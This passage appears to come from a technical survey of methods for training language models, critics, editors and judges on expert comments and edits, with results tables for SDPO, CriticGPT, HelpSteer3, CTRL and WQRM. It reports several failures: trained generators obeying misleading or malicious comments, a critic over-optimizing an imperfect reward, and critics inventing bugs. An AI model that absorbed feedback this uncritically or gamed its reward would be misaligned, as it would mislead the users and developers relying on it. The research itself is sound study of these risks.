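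They also tested a second method, which combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training the generator to predict the comment on each of its drafts. When only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the generator can learn little from scores, but it still receives a comment on every failed attempt. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also recommends training on this prediction task, after finding that self-distillation, described below, brought only modest gains for AI agents.

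The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the comments. The table shows the quality of first drafts written without any comment. The first three rows give percentages of correct answers, and the last two give scores out of 10 from language-model judges.

| Test | Untrained | Scores only (GRPO) | GRPO on drafts and revisions | Learning from revisions | Predicting comments |
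|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The middle column shows whether practice at revising is enough to improve the generator's first drafts. In that condition, the generator received the comments and earned rewards for both its drafts and its revisions, but it wasn't trained to write the revision straight away. On three of the five tests, its first drafts were no better than those of a generator trained on scores alone. On Binary Matrix they were much better, so practice at revising sometimes carries over to first drafts, but a developer can't count on it.

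The gains are very large on puzzles and a few points on mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the test resembles the training tasks. The story results are the closest to expert review, but no person judged them.

### Self-distillation from the comment

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid writing a revision at all. Their method, called SDPO, has the generator write a draft and then computes the probability of each token of that draft twice, first with only the task in the prompt and then with the comment as well. The model with the comment in its prompt acts as the teacher of the same model without it. For the token $y_t$, which follows the tokens $y_{<t}$, the training signal is

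$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose "strokes" has a probability of 0.6 in the original draft and 0.03 once the prompt includes the specialist's comment. Then $A_t = \ln(0.03/0.6)$, about −3, and training makes the word much less probable. A word whose probability doesn't change gets a signal of zero. SALT, described in the previous section, also assigns credit word by word, but it needs the reviewer's revision.

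The full method makes the same comparison for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can also raise the probability of words that aren't in the draft. The teacher has to change more slowly than the generator, because training eventually broke down when the two were always identical.

The comments in the main experiment came from programs. Qwen3-8B attempted 131 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and received error messages and failed test cases. If one of its other attempts at the problem had succeeded, the teacher also received that solution. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions, a method similar to ILF, reached 42.7%.

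Results from an earlier point in training show how much each source of help contributed. The generator reached 39.9% with only the program's messages, 42.6% with only its own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. The messages added 12 points on their own, nearly as much as the solutions did, and almost six points when combined with the solutions.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to comments from people. The researchers used 14,000 logged conversations between members of the public and older OpenAI models, taken from a collection filtered for complaints and requests for changes. They treated each user's next message as a comment on the previous answer. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its creative-writing score on another benchmark rose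 from 13.7 to 16.2. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate was 50.7% and the creative-writing score was 14.0.

These gains are small, and the users weren't experts. But the experiment resembles the situation of a developer whose stored comments are about an older model's drafts. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%, while SDPO on the same conversations raised the rate to 46.1%.

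How the comment is written also affects what the generator learns. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on 282 mathematics problems and varied the teacher's input. When the teacher received a step-by-step critique from a larger model, 35.8% of the generator's attempts at 30 new problems were correct. The figure was 30.6% when the teacher received a complete reference solution instead, and 19.7% with GRPO. They picked each method's best checkpoint using those same 30 problems, so the size of the gaps is unreliable.

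Their explanation is more persuasive than the scores. A reference solution uses different notation and phrasing from the draft, so the teacher lowers the probability of correct steps as well as wrong ones. The critic avoided this by copying the correct steps word for word and rewriting only the faulty ones. A critique containing only "This step is correct" also lowered the probability of correct steps. So the most effective comment was very close to a lightly edited draft, which a reviewer who edits sparingly has already produced.

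### Whether a comment teaches more than a score

Song and colleagues tested this by replacing each comment with a sentence that told the generator only whether its answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked less well on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, so the content of the comments mattered. However, the commenter was about 30 times larger than the generator, and its comments passed on some of its knowledge. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, where one model supplied both the comments and the scores, training on comments and training on scores worked equally well. The algorithms differ too much for a strict comparison, but the most likely explanation is that comments help most when the commenter has knowledge that the generator lacks and a score can't convey. That favours expert reviewers, who are chosen for their knowledge.

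The gain also depends on how well the generator can use the comments, because in SDPO the generator is its own teacher. SDPO beat GRPO by a clear margin on the larger Qwen3 models but only slightly on the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO on the older 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

Comments add little where the score is already detailed. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, a benchmark that scores programs on speed as well as correctness. Self-distillation reached 26.3% with the execution results in the teacher's prompt and 30.4% without them. The generator was a 120-billion-parameter model, and the error messages may have given it no new information.

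A comment can also be correct and still not help. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) gave a generator comments from an untrained critic, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 39.6%, compared with 36.6% for reinforcement learning without comments. Accuracy rose to 46.6% when they trained the critic to write comments that improved the generator's answers. This shows that useful comments are hard to write, but it doesn't show that their effect lasts, because the generator still had the comments during the test in both cases.

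An expert's comment may rely on a document that the generator never received. Training on such a comment teaches the generator to guess, just as training on such edits does. These puzzles and programming tasks mostly avoid this problem. A comment on a mathematics problem, for example, usually points out something the generator could have worked out from the problem itself. For expert review, a developer should keep comments that point to something in the generator's source material or state a general rule, and drop those that supply a missing fact.

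### Learning to obey wrong comments

Every method above can pass on a reviewer's mistakes. For example, the specialist might confuse two trials and write that strokes fell by a fifth. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on comments may learn to follow them indiscriminately.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the comment in the prompt strongly affected the trained generator's accuracy. When the prompt asked for an answer that would earn the comment "incoherent and incomplete", the generator solved 17.1% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 68.5% when the prompt contained praise. An ordinary instruction-tuned model given the same two comments scored 77.4% and 76.2%, so the large effect came from the training. Luo and colleagues regard this as useful control, and it is, provided that the comments in the training data are honest. If reviewers often praise bad work, the generator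 learns to produce bad work when the prompt contains praise.

SDPO gives some protection against irrelevant comments. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27\*4?", Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the signal was close to zero for every token. SDPO doesn't protect against comments that are relevant but wrong. In a simulation, the researchers trained a model on the reactions of a user who liked short, casual answers, then reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed its style too. That is desirable when a user changes their mind, but the model would adapt just as readily to a mistaken reviewer. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from malicious feedback.

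Even a correct comment can do harm if the generator applies it too widely. Luo and colleagues found a feedback loop in the online stage, where short answers received praise for conciseness and training then made the next answers even shorter. After they removed comments about length, answers grew steadily longer.

The best remedy for mistaken comments is to check the revisions they lead to before training on them. ILF's code experiment rejected any revision that failed the tests, even if it followed the comment. The filter for summaries offered much less protection because it selected revisions for incorporating the comment, so it could favour the one that followed a mistaken comment most closely. Song and colleagues' weights also help, because they make a revision less probable if it scores worse than the average draft.

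SDPO alone has no such check, but Hübotter and colleagues also tried mixing its signal with GRPO's, which depends only on the score. The mixture helped their weakest model, whose teacher was unreliable, and slightly hurt stronger ones. It might also limit the damage from unreliable reviewers, though the researchers didn't test that.

None of these experiments tested what happens when a known share of the comments is wrong, and several excluded wrong comments. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that the comments on code were correct, and Kara and Ersoy gave their critic the reference solution and used only problems that the critic could solve. Expert prose can't be checked by running tests, so a second expert or a judge has to check the comments, and the judge can itself be wrong. A developer could at least plant some wrong comments in a trial run and count how many of the errors appear in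 the generator's later drafts.

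## Training critics and editors on reviewers' comments and edits

Developers can also train a critic model on a store of expert comments to write similar ones, and train an editor model on the matching edits to carry out those comments. The two models can then review every new draft, including those that no expert has time to read. However, the critic may invent faults, and while a person can ignore a false comment, an editor model that follows one damages a good draft.

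### Imitating comments on summaries

Researchers at OpenAI tried this early and on a large scale. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to write questions about stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, such as "Summarize the story's setting". A model wrote short answers, and the contractors listed each answer's faults, roughly in order of importance. Each comment had to cover a single fault and could not be vague, like "This answer could be better". The contractors also graded each fault from minor to critical and, in much of the data, revised the answer to fix it.

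Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned one model to write, comment on and revise summaries, using data that included 15,277 comments on summaries. The model also learned to predict whether an answer had any faults and whether a given comment was helpful. Those predictions are necessary because the model will comment on any answer, even a perfect one.

The researchers tested whether the comments helped people by asking contractors to list as many faults as they could in a set of summaries, sometimes with up to eight of the critic's comments on screen. With the comments, contractors found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. Some of those faults could have been imaginary, so other contractors wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The writers of the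 misleading summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' comments valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra comments were about as reliable as the rest.

That result depends on a person choosing which comments to keep. Raters found the critic's comments helpful less often than comments written by people, and the critic's comments did little to improve automatic revisions. Revisions based on a comment were better than revisions made without one only when the model first picked the best of several comments. Writing several revisions without comments and keeping the best may have worked even better.

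The critic also seemed to leave out some of what the model could detect. The researchers got better summaries when they chose between two using the model's own prediction of faults than when they chose by how serious people found its comments. Saunders and colleagues add that a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to write a comment that none of the people it learned from would have written.

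### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI's next critic learned from ratings of its comments instead of imitating human ones. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review.
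2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks three model-written reviews of the code alongside their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write reviews that the reward model scores highly.

Planting the bug makes the reviews easier to rate. A rater who doesn't know what's wrong with a program can't easily tell whether a review has missed the main fault, and may believe a confident false claim. Contractors agreed more often about which of two reviews was better when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the ratings were noisier.

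The method also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. For the same reason, a critic trained on one specialist's comments would probably miss faults that the specialist seldom mentions.

The contractors who competed with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its reviews to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. The researchers expect that some people could outperform the models, so the comparison is weak evidence about top specialists.

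CriticGPT found more bugs partly because it made more claims, but this also led to more false claims. Its reviews contained far more invented bugs and petty complaints than the contractors' reviews, though fewer than ChatGPT's. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they rejected, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs.

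The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining. For each program they generated 28 candidate reviews and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer reviews, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training data. The best setting presumably depends on who receives the review, and a critic whose comments go straight to an editor model should be more cautious than one that advises a person.

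A test on ChatGPT's training data gives a rough idea of how often CriticGPT raises false alarms. The critic reviewed answers that one contractor had called "flawless", most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, a person who read its review substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. A second contractor working without reviews marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic found real faults outside code, its training area, but about three quarters of its warnings pointed to nothing serious.

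CriticGPT didn't significantly help contractors on difficult programming-contest problems, where they had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct. McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a generator on the ratings that people gave with CriticGPT's help, so they showed that it improved reviews but not whether it would improve later drafts.

### Collecting and cleaning comments

HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset, covers general questions, science, programming and 13 natural languages. Wang and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries and banned them from using language models. The annotators commented on open models' answers to real users' questions. Each comment had to begin by rating the answer on a fixed scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", which made it easy to compare annotators. Annotators saw two answers to each question before finalizing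 their comments, to discourage harsh criticism of minor issues.

The researchers then cleaned the data in several steps:

- **Agreement.** Of the three to five comments on each answer, they kept the three whose ratings agreed most. If those three still disagreed widely, they dropped the answer from the critic's training data. Early checks suggested that outliers were usually mistaken, although the filter also removes the one reviewer who noticed something the others missed.
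- **Choice of drafts to edit.** The people who edited the answers received only those of middling quality. An answer that most annotators called perfectly helpful has nothing to fix. One that most called not helpful needs rewriting from scratch, which teaches a model little about applying comments.
- **Match between comment and edit.** A language model checked which comments each editor's summary of changes addressed. The researchers removed the rest from the editor model's training data, since they would have taught it to ignore comments. This left an average of 2.3 comments per edit.
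- **Order.** They included the comments on each answer in every possible order, so that the editor model wouldn't treat the first as the most important.

The result was 81,642 answers with comments, of which 14,461 also had usable edits.

In a much smaller project at Amazon, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) collected about 1,000 records for *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*. The same annotator commented on an answer and revised it. To make the revision match the comment, the instructions required it to address every point and change nothing else. A second annotator checked each record. Annotators also had to point to specific sentences or phrases and avoid wording such as "in my opinion".

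Experts at work fix some faults without mentioning them and mention others without fixing them, so they follow neither rule. A developer with records of this work needs a filter like NVIDIA's to train the editor model, but can still train the critic on comments that nobody acted on.

Early in the HelpSteer3 project, some editors ignored the reviewers' comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors found deleting easier than writing. The same difference in effort can bias preference training towards short notes. They had the affected answers edited again and kept the bad edits as negative examples.

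### An editor that copies the draft

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B as a critic and another as an editor. When trained only by imitation, the editor returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults.

The cause probably lies in how supervised fine-tuning measures success. The editor receives the task $x$, the draft $y$ and the comments $c$, and training minimizes

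$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y'_t \mid x, y, c, y'_{<t}),$$

where $y'_t$ is the revision's next token. As when a generator imitates revisions, every token counts equally, but the editor can copy most of them from the draft. If a reviewer changes ten words in a 200-word answer, an editor that copies the draft gets 95% of the words right.

The editor always picked the most probable next token, which may have made this worse. Suppose a draft has five places that might need a change, and the editor gives the original word a probability of 0.6 at each one. These probabilities imply only a $0.6^5$, or about 8%, chance that all five words should stay. But the original word is the most probable choice each time, so the editor changes nothing.

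To stop the model from copying the draft unchanged, Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from 3,274 answers. They paired each good edit with an edit that ignored the comments, and also with an unchanged copy of the draft. They then trained a reward model to score the good edit higher, and 45 steps of reinforcement learning against it eliminated the copying. Producing the unchanged copies takes no extra work, so any developer with drafts and revisions can add such pairs.

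An editor trained this way is trained on almost no examples of drafts that should stay as they are, so the critic has to identify those drafts. Before editing begins, NVIDIA's system discards any comment that describes the draft as perfectly helpful.

### How much the comments contributed

Wang and colleagues tested the system on drafts by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, then a leading open model. Arena Hard consists of difficult user questions and AlpacaEval of easier ones, and a language model judges the answers in both. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for answer length.

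| System | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| Trained critic and trained editor | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 | 2,614 |
| Same, without reinforcement learning | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 | 2,284 |
| Trained editor without comments | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 | 2,534 |
| Trained critic, generator as editor | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 | 2,321 |
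| Generator as critic and editor | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 | 3,587 |

The editor without comments had no reinforcement learning, so it is fairest to compare it with the third row. In that comparison, comments added 1.9 points on Arena Hard, but the error intervals overlap. The intervals for the full system and the generator alone also overlap. Editing without comments scored highest on the easier questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that comments help with hard questions and are unnecessary for simple ones, which is plausible but based on small differences.

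Jin and colleagues at Amazon found a similar result with human raters. They trained one model to write a draft, a comment and a revision, and another to go from draft to revision without a comment. In 54.0% of comparisons, raters preferred the model that wrote comments. The comparison used at most 486 questions, so this preference could be due to chance.

The system improved weaker drafts much more than stronger ones. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, the Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8, far beyond the margin of error. Nobody ran this test without comments, so the gain reflects the combined effect of the critic and editor.

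In a small human check at NVIDIA, in-house annotators compared answers to 50 questions and set aside six where at least one annotator found both answers invalid. Of the remaining 44, they rated the system's answer better in 16 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If neither system were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

That check also tested more than commenting and editing, because it compared a single ordinary draft with a scaled-up system that wrote eight drafts, applied up to 16 useful comments to each, and had a judge pick the best result. Picking the best of 16 unedited drafts already raised the Arena Hard score to 88.5. The scaled-up system reached 91.0 with about the same amount of generated text, and 92.7 with a newer judge.

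Many of the critic's comments described the draft without suggesting any improvement, so Wang and colleagues had to generate 64 comments to get 16 useful ones. They ranked the comments by counting words such as "however" and "lack". The critic presumably learned to write descriptive comments from the annotators, whose task was to assess how helpful an answer was. Reviewers whose comments will train a critic should therefore state what needs to change.

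### Training the generator on the edited answers

The scaled-up system generates about 16 times as much text as a single answer. To avoid this extra computation, Wang and colleagues ran it once on about 22,000 questions and fine-tuned generators to produce the final answers directly, a process called distillation. This resembles imitation learning from language feedback, except that a trained critic replaces the human commenter.

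Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.3 to 55.5 on Arena Hard, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8. Their answers also became much longer, going from an average of 1,320 to 3,380 characters for the 8B model and from 1,828 to 2,838 for the 70B model. Automated judges often give longer answers higher scores, but the length-corrected AlpacaEval scores also rose, from 20.9 to 41.5 for the 8B model and from 35.0 to 61.6 for the 70B model, so length can't explain the whole gain.

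Both models learned from a stronger model's drafts, which could account for much of the improvement. Nemotron is a cleaner test because it trained on improved versions of its own drafts. Its Arena Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4, with error intervals that narrowly miss overlapping, and its answers became only 14% longer. But a judge had selected the improved versions, and the researchers didn't compare them with the best unedited drafts. The experiment shows that the benefit of reviewing and selecting drafts can last after the critic and editor are no longer used, but not how much of that benefit came from the comments.

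### Rewarding comments for the revisions they produce

A critic trained by imitation learns to sound like a reviewer, whether or not its comments lead to better drafts. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic for results instead. Their method, CTRL, works on programming problems. The critic writes several comments on a program, a fixed generator revises the program once for each comment, and a computer runs the tests. The reward $R(y_i)$ is 1 if the revision that followed comment $i$ passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training makes the comment more or less probable in proportion to

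$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that program. If one of four comments leads to a working revision, its $A_i$ is about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6.

Xie and colleagues trained the critic by imitation before this stage, so the critic before and after this stage can be compared directly on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and the critic was trained from the same model. All figures are percentages of all programs.

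| Source of the comments | Passed after revision | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic trained by imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic then trained on results | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Same critic, five rounds of revision | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The critic trained by imitation helped repair more programs than the untrained one, but its comments broke more than a third of the programs that already worked (3.03 of 7.88 percentage points). Training on results cut that share to about a ninth.

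This is weak evidence against imitating human reviewers, because the model itself wrote the comments used in the imitation stage. It wrote them after seeing test results that the critic no longer had when it was in use, so the critic may have learned to name specific errors without the evidence for them. The same problem arises when an expert comments with the patient's chart open but the critic sees only the note.

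A critic rewarded for results improves only what the reward measures. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, more revised programs passed their tests, but the share that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%. The gain in passing programs was also smaller there, from 30.5% to 33.2%. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, the trained critic's comments helped less than the untrained critic's on LiveCodeBench (33.4% against 35.4%) but more on CodeContests.

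Stories have no tests to pass, so Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the critic according to predicted human ratings of its comments. No one revised a story during training. People had already rated 1,920 model-written comments on three questions: whether the comment identified the story's biggest problem (priority), whether it was valid and specific to the story (specificity), and whether following it would improve the story (actionability). Three small reward models learned to predict these ratings, and the critic's reward was the average of their scores.

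Five people with writing or editing experience then rated the comments of several critics for overall constructiveness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained Gemma 2 9B scored 3.55, the critic trained on all three rewards 3.69, and one trained on actionability alone 4.01. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger 2025 model, scored 3.19. The raters agreed only weakly, but the top score for the critic trained on actionability fits the experience with HelpSteer3, where the most useful comments suggested an improvement.

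A critic trained only on the priority reward achieved the highest predicted priority scores, but on two of the three story collections, a panel of language-model judges ranked its comments below those of the untrained model. This looks like over-optimization, since priority was the quality that the reward models predicted least accurately. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that none of their rewards specifically measures factual accuracy, so a critic could score well with precise, practical advice based on a misreading of the story.

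For expert text, a developer could combine the two approaches by having an editor model follow each comment and a judge compare the revision with the draft. This rewards each comment for the revision it leads to, as CTRL does, but the reward is only as reliable as the judge. The mathematics experiment by Singh and colleagues, which trained a critic to improve a generator's answers, avoided that difficulty because the problems had known answers.

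### What human comments still add

Both kinds of reward still require people where no computer can check the work. Stahl and colleagues needed human ratings to define a good comment, and a judge of revisions likewise needs expert verdicts.

People are also most useful for finding faults, since models are already good at fixing them once someone points them out. Jin and colleagues tested finding and fixing separately on 551 answers with known errors, using ChatGPT to grade the results out of 5. Their best model scored 4.9 for following a detailed comment but only 3.2 for identifying the fault. It was better at spotting unclear writing (3.5) than factual or logical errors (2.9). The model, based on Falcon 40B, is obsolete and current models find far more faults, but an expert with limited time should probably still comment on facts first and leave clarity to the critic.

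A small number of good comments may be enough to start. In Amazon's experiments, the quality of revisions improved quickly up to about 600 records and levelled off at around 800. This result applies to general questions, so a specialist field with many rare faults may need more.

Once a critic exists, reviewers can sort its comments instead of writing them all. Saunders and colleagues suggest that this would suit subjective work, because each reviewer could rank the comments they care about without finding every fault. In their experiment, reviewers edited only 15.3% of the critic's comments they used. A comment a reviewer accepts with one click is weaker evidence of their judgment than one they wrote unprompted, and a critic trained on its own accepted comments will keep missing the same faults. The correction record should therefore show who first wrote each comment, and experts should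 review some drafts before seeing the critic's comments.

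## Training judges on corrections

A critic can list a draft's faults, but choosing between drafts takes a judge, and edits can train one directly. The reviewer presumably thinks the revision is better than the draft, so the judge should score it higher. Let $s(y)$ be the judge's score for a text $y$. The usual way to train a judge on pairs, the Bradley–Terry method, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(s(y') - s(y)\bigr),$$

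where $y$ is the draft and $y'$ is the revision, as before. A reviewer who scores both texts provides two further data points, because the judge can also learn to reproduce the scores. For the trial summary, with its scores of 3 and 8, this means minimizing

$$\bigl(s(y) - 3\bigr)^2 + \bigl(s(y') - 8\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the judge currently gives the draft 5 and the revision 6. The first loss is only 0.31, compared with 0.69 for a tie, because the ranking is correct. The second loss is 8, because the judge scores the draft too high and the revision too low. Only the second loss trains the judge to score on an absolute scale. A judge trained with only the first loss can rank two answers to the same task, but its scores aren't comparable between tasks.

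### The writers behind LAMP

LAMP, the corpus of edited paragraphs from *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, provides both kinds of data. The 18 professional writers who edited them had all studied creative writing at MFA level, and most of the paragraphs were literary fiction.

The categories of flaw also came from writers. In a pilot, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each flaw in their own words, which produced 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition (spelling out what the reader can infer), purple prose (overly ornate writing), poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward word choice and inconsistent tense. Writers in the main study could also choose "Other", but chose it for only 10 of 8,035 edits.

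The list of categories is fairly complete, but writers often apply it differently. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match. Training a judge on the edits and scores, without the categories, avoids the noise from this disagreement over categories.

One writer gave drafts a median score of 7 and another gave a median of 2, so the researchers also standardized each writer's scores, then converted them back to a scale from 1 to 10. This removes differences in strictness, but also any real differences between the sets of drafts the writers received.

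Training on pairs assumes that the revision is better than the draft, and the researchers tested this. Twelve of the writers ranked the original draft, a writer's edit and a language model's edit of each of 200 paragraphs they had never seen, without knowing who or what had edited them. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time, with an average rank of 1.5, compared with 2.5 for the draft. Other writers therefore usually shared the editor's preference, although they agreed only moderately on the full rankings.

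Edit distance was a poorer guide to quality. Writers changed weak drafts more than strong ones, but the correlation between the amount of editing and the draft's score was only −0.31, even though the same writer edited and scored each draft.

### Writing Quality Reward Models

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a version of LAMP with 1,282 pairs to train judges called Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM). They trained one version on pairs, one on scores and one on both. Their best judge started from ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it.

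These judges receive only the paragraphs, not the writing instruction, so they can't check whether a paragraph does what the user asked. They also couldn't determine which sentence about the trial was true.

The researchers tested the judges on five sets of pairs. The table compares the combined version with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and with two OpenAI models that received only a prompt. The figures are percentages of correct choices, and guessing would score 50.

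| Test set | What it compares | WQRM | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors' paragraphs and machine versions of them | 99.8 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | Magazine stories and machine-written ones, ranked by experts | 80.6 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test set | Machine drafts and edits of them, ranked by writers | 72.6 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
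| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and MFA students imitating them | 67.3 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena | Pairs of machine-written texts, judged by crowd votes | 51.0 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

On Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, nobody compared the two texts. The researchers assumed that the published author's was better.

Prompted models of the time did badly. GPT-4o preferred the machine's version to the published author's in over 90% of pairs, and adding five examples to its prompt raised its average to only 54.3%. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51.7% and 46.0%. Skywork, a general-purpose reward model that scores 93% on a standard test of such models, averaged 60.5%.

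Scores were valuable training data. The ModernBERT judge averaged 73.4% when trained on scores alone and 67.7% when trained on pairs alone. It was also the most accurate on held-out LAMP edits when trained on scores alone, at 76.1%. However, most of the difference in the averages comes from Art or Artifice, which has only 144 comparisons, and training on pairs worked better on Style Mimic. Collecting scores still seems worthwhile because it adds little to the reviewer's work.

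### Machine style or quality

Pangram detects machine-written text and doesn't assess writing quality, but its 65.0% average on this benchmark beat every prompted model because the human-written text usually wins. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model can judge writing quality, and WQRM could also be scoring well by detecting machine-written text.

The average counts all five sets equally, so the nearly perfect result on Synthetic Mirror strongly affects it. Without that set, the averages are 67.9% for WQRM, 63.5% for o3 and 56.2% for Pangram. Excluding the LAMP test set too, which comes from the same source as the training data, o3 leads WQRM 70.8% to 66.3%. WQRM's advantage over o3 therefore comes entirely from telling human text from machine text and from predicting how writers would rank LAMP paragraphs.

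Still, WQRM does more than detect machine-written text. On the LAMP test set, it was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the detector Pangram. On Style Mimic, which contains no machine-written text, WQRM scored 67.3% and Pangram did no better than chance.

A later experiment also supports this. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers mark up human- and machine-written fiction phrase by phrase. Passages with higher WQRM scores contained more phrases that the writers judged creative and more that fitted their context. Scores from the detector Pangram predicted neither. The comparison is a little unfair because Pangram gave every machine-written passage the same score and so couldn't rank them. The two projects also share an author.

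Chakrabarty and colleagues also applied the edits to each test paragraph one at a time. The median WQRM score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although WQRM had trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none. WQRM most likely produced all these results because it learned the typical faults of 2024 models, some of which also occur in weaker human prose. That makes it useful for reviewing drafts from those models, but it will need training on new edits as the faults change.

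WQRM predicted the crowd votes no better than chance, either because the votes are noisy or because the public likes some of what trained writers cut. Before collecting edits, a developer should therefore decide whose verdicts the judge should predict.

### Choosing among 20 edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as editor models on the same corpus. The editor lists the draft's weak passages with their categories, rewrites each passage and inserts the rewrites into the draft. This format should make it harder for the editor to copy the draft unchanged, which NVIDIA's editor did at first.

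The researchers then tested the editor and the judge together on 100 new drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy:

1. The editor writes 20 edited versions of the draft.
2. WQRM scores them all, and the researchers discard any that score below the draft.
3. Three of nine professional writers rank the draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest score.

The draft had an average rank of 2.26, the random edit 2.09 and the highest-scoring edit 1.58. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing among the edits. Even the random edit had a small advantage, because it came from the versions that had passed the judge's filter.

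The writers' choices matched WQRM's in 66% of comparisons overall and in 72.2% of those where the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with WQRM's choice only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart. A developer could accept WQRM's choice when the gap is wide and ask an expert when it is narrow.

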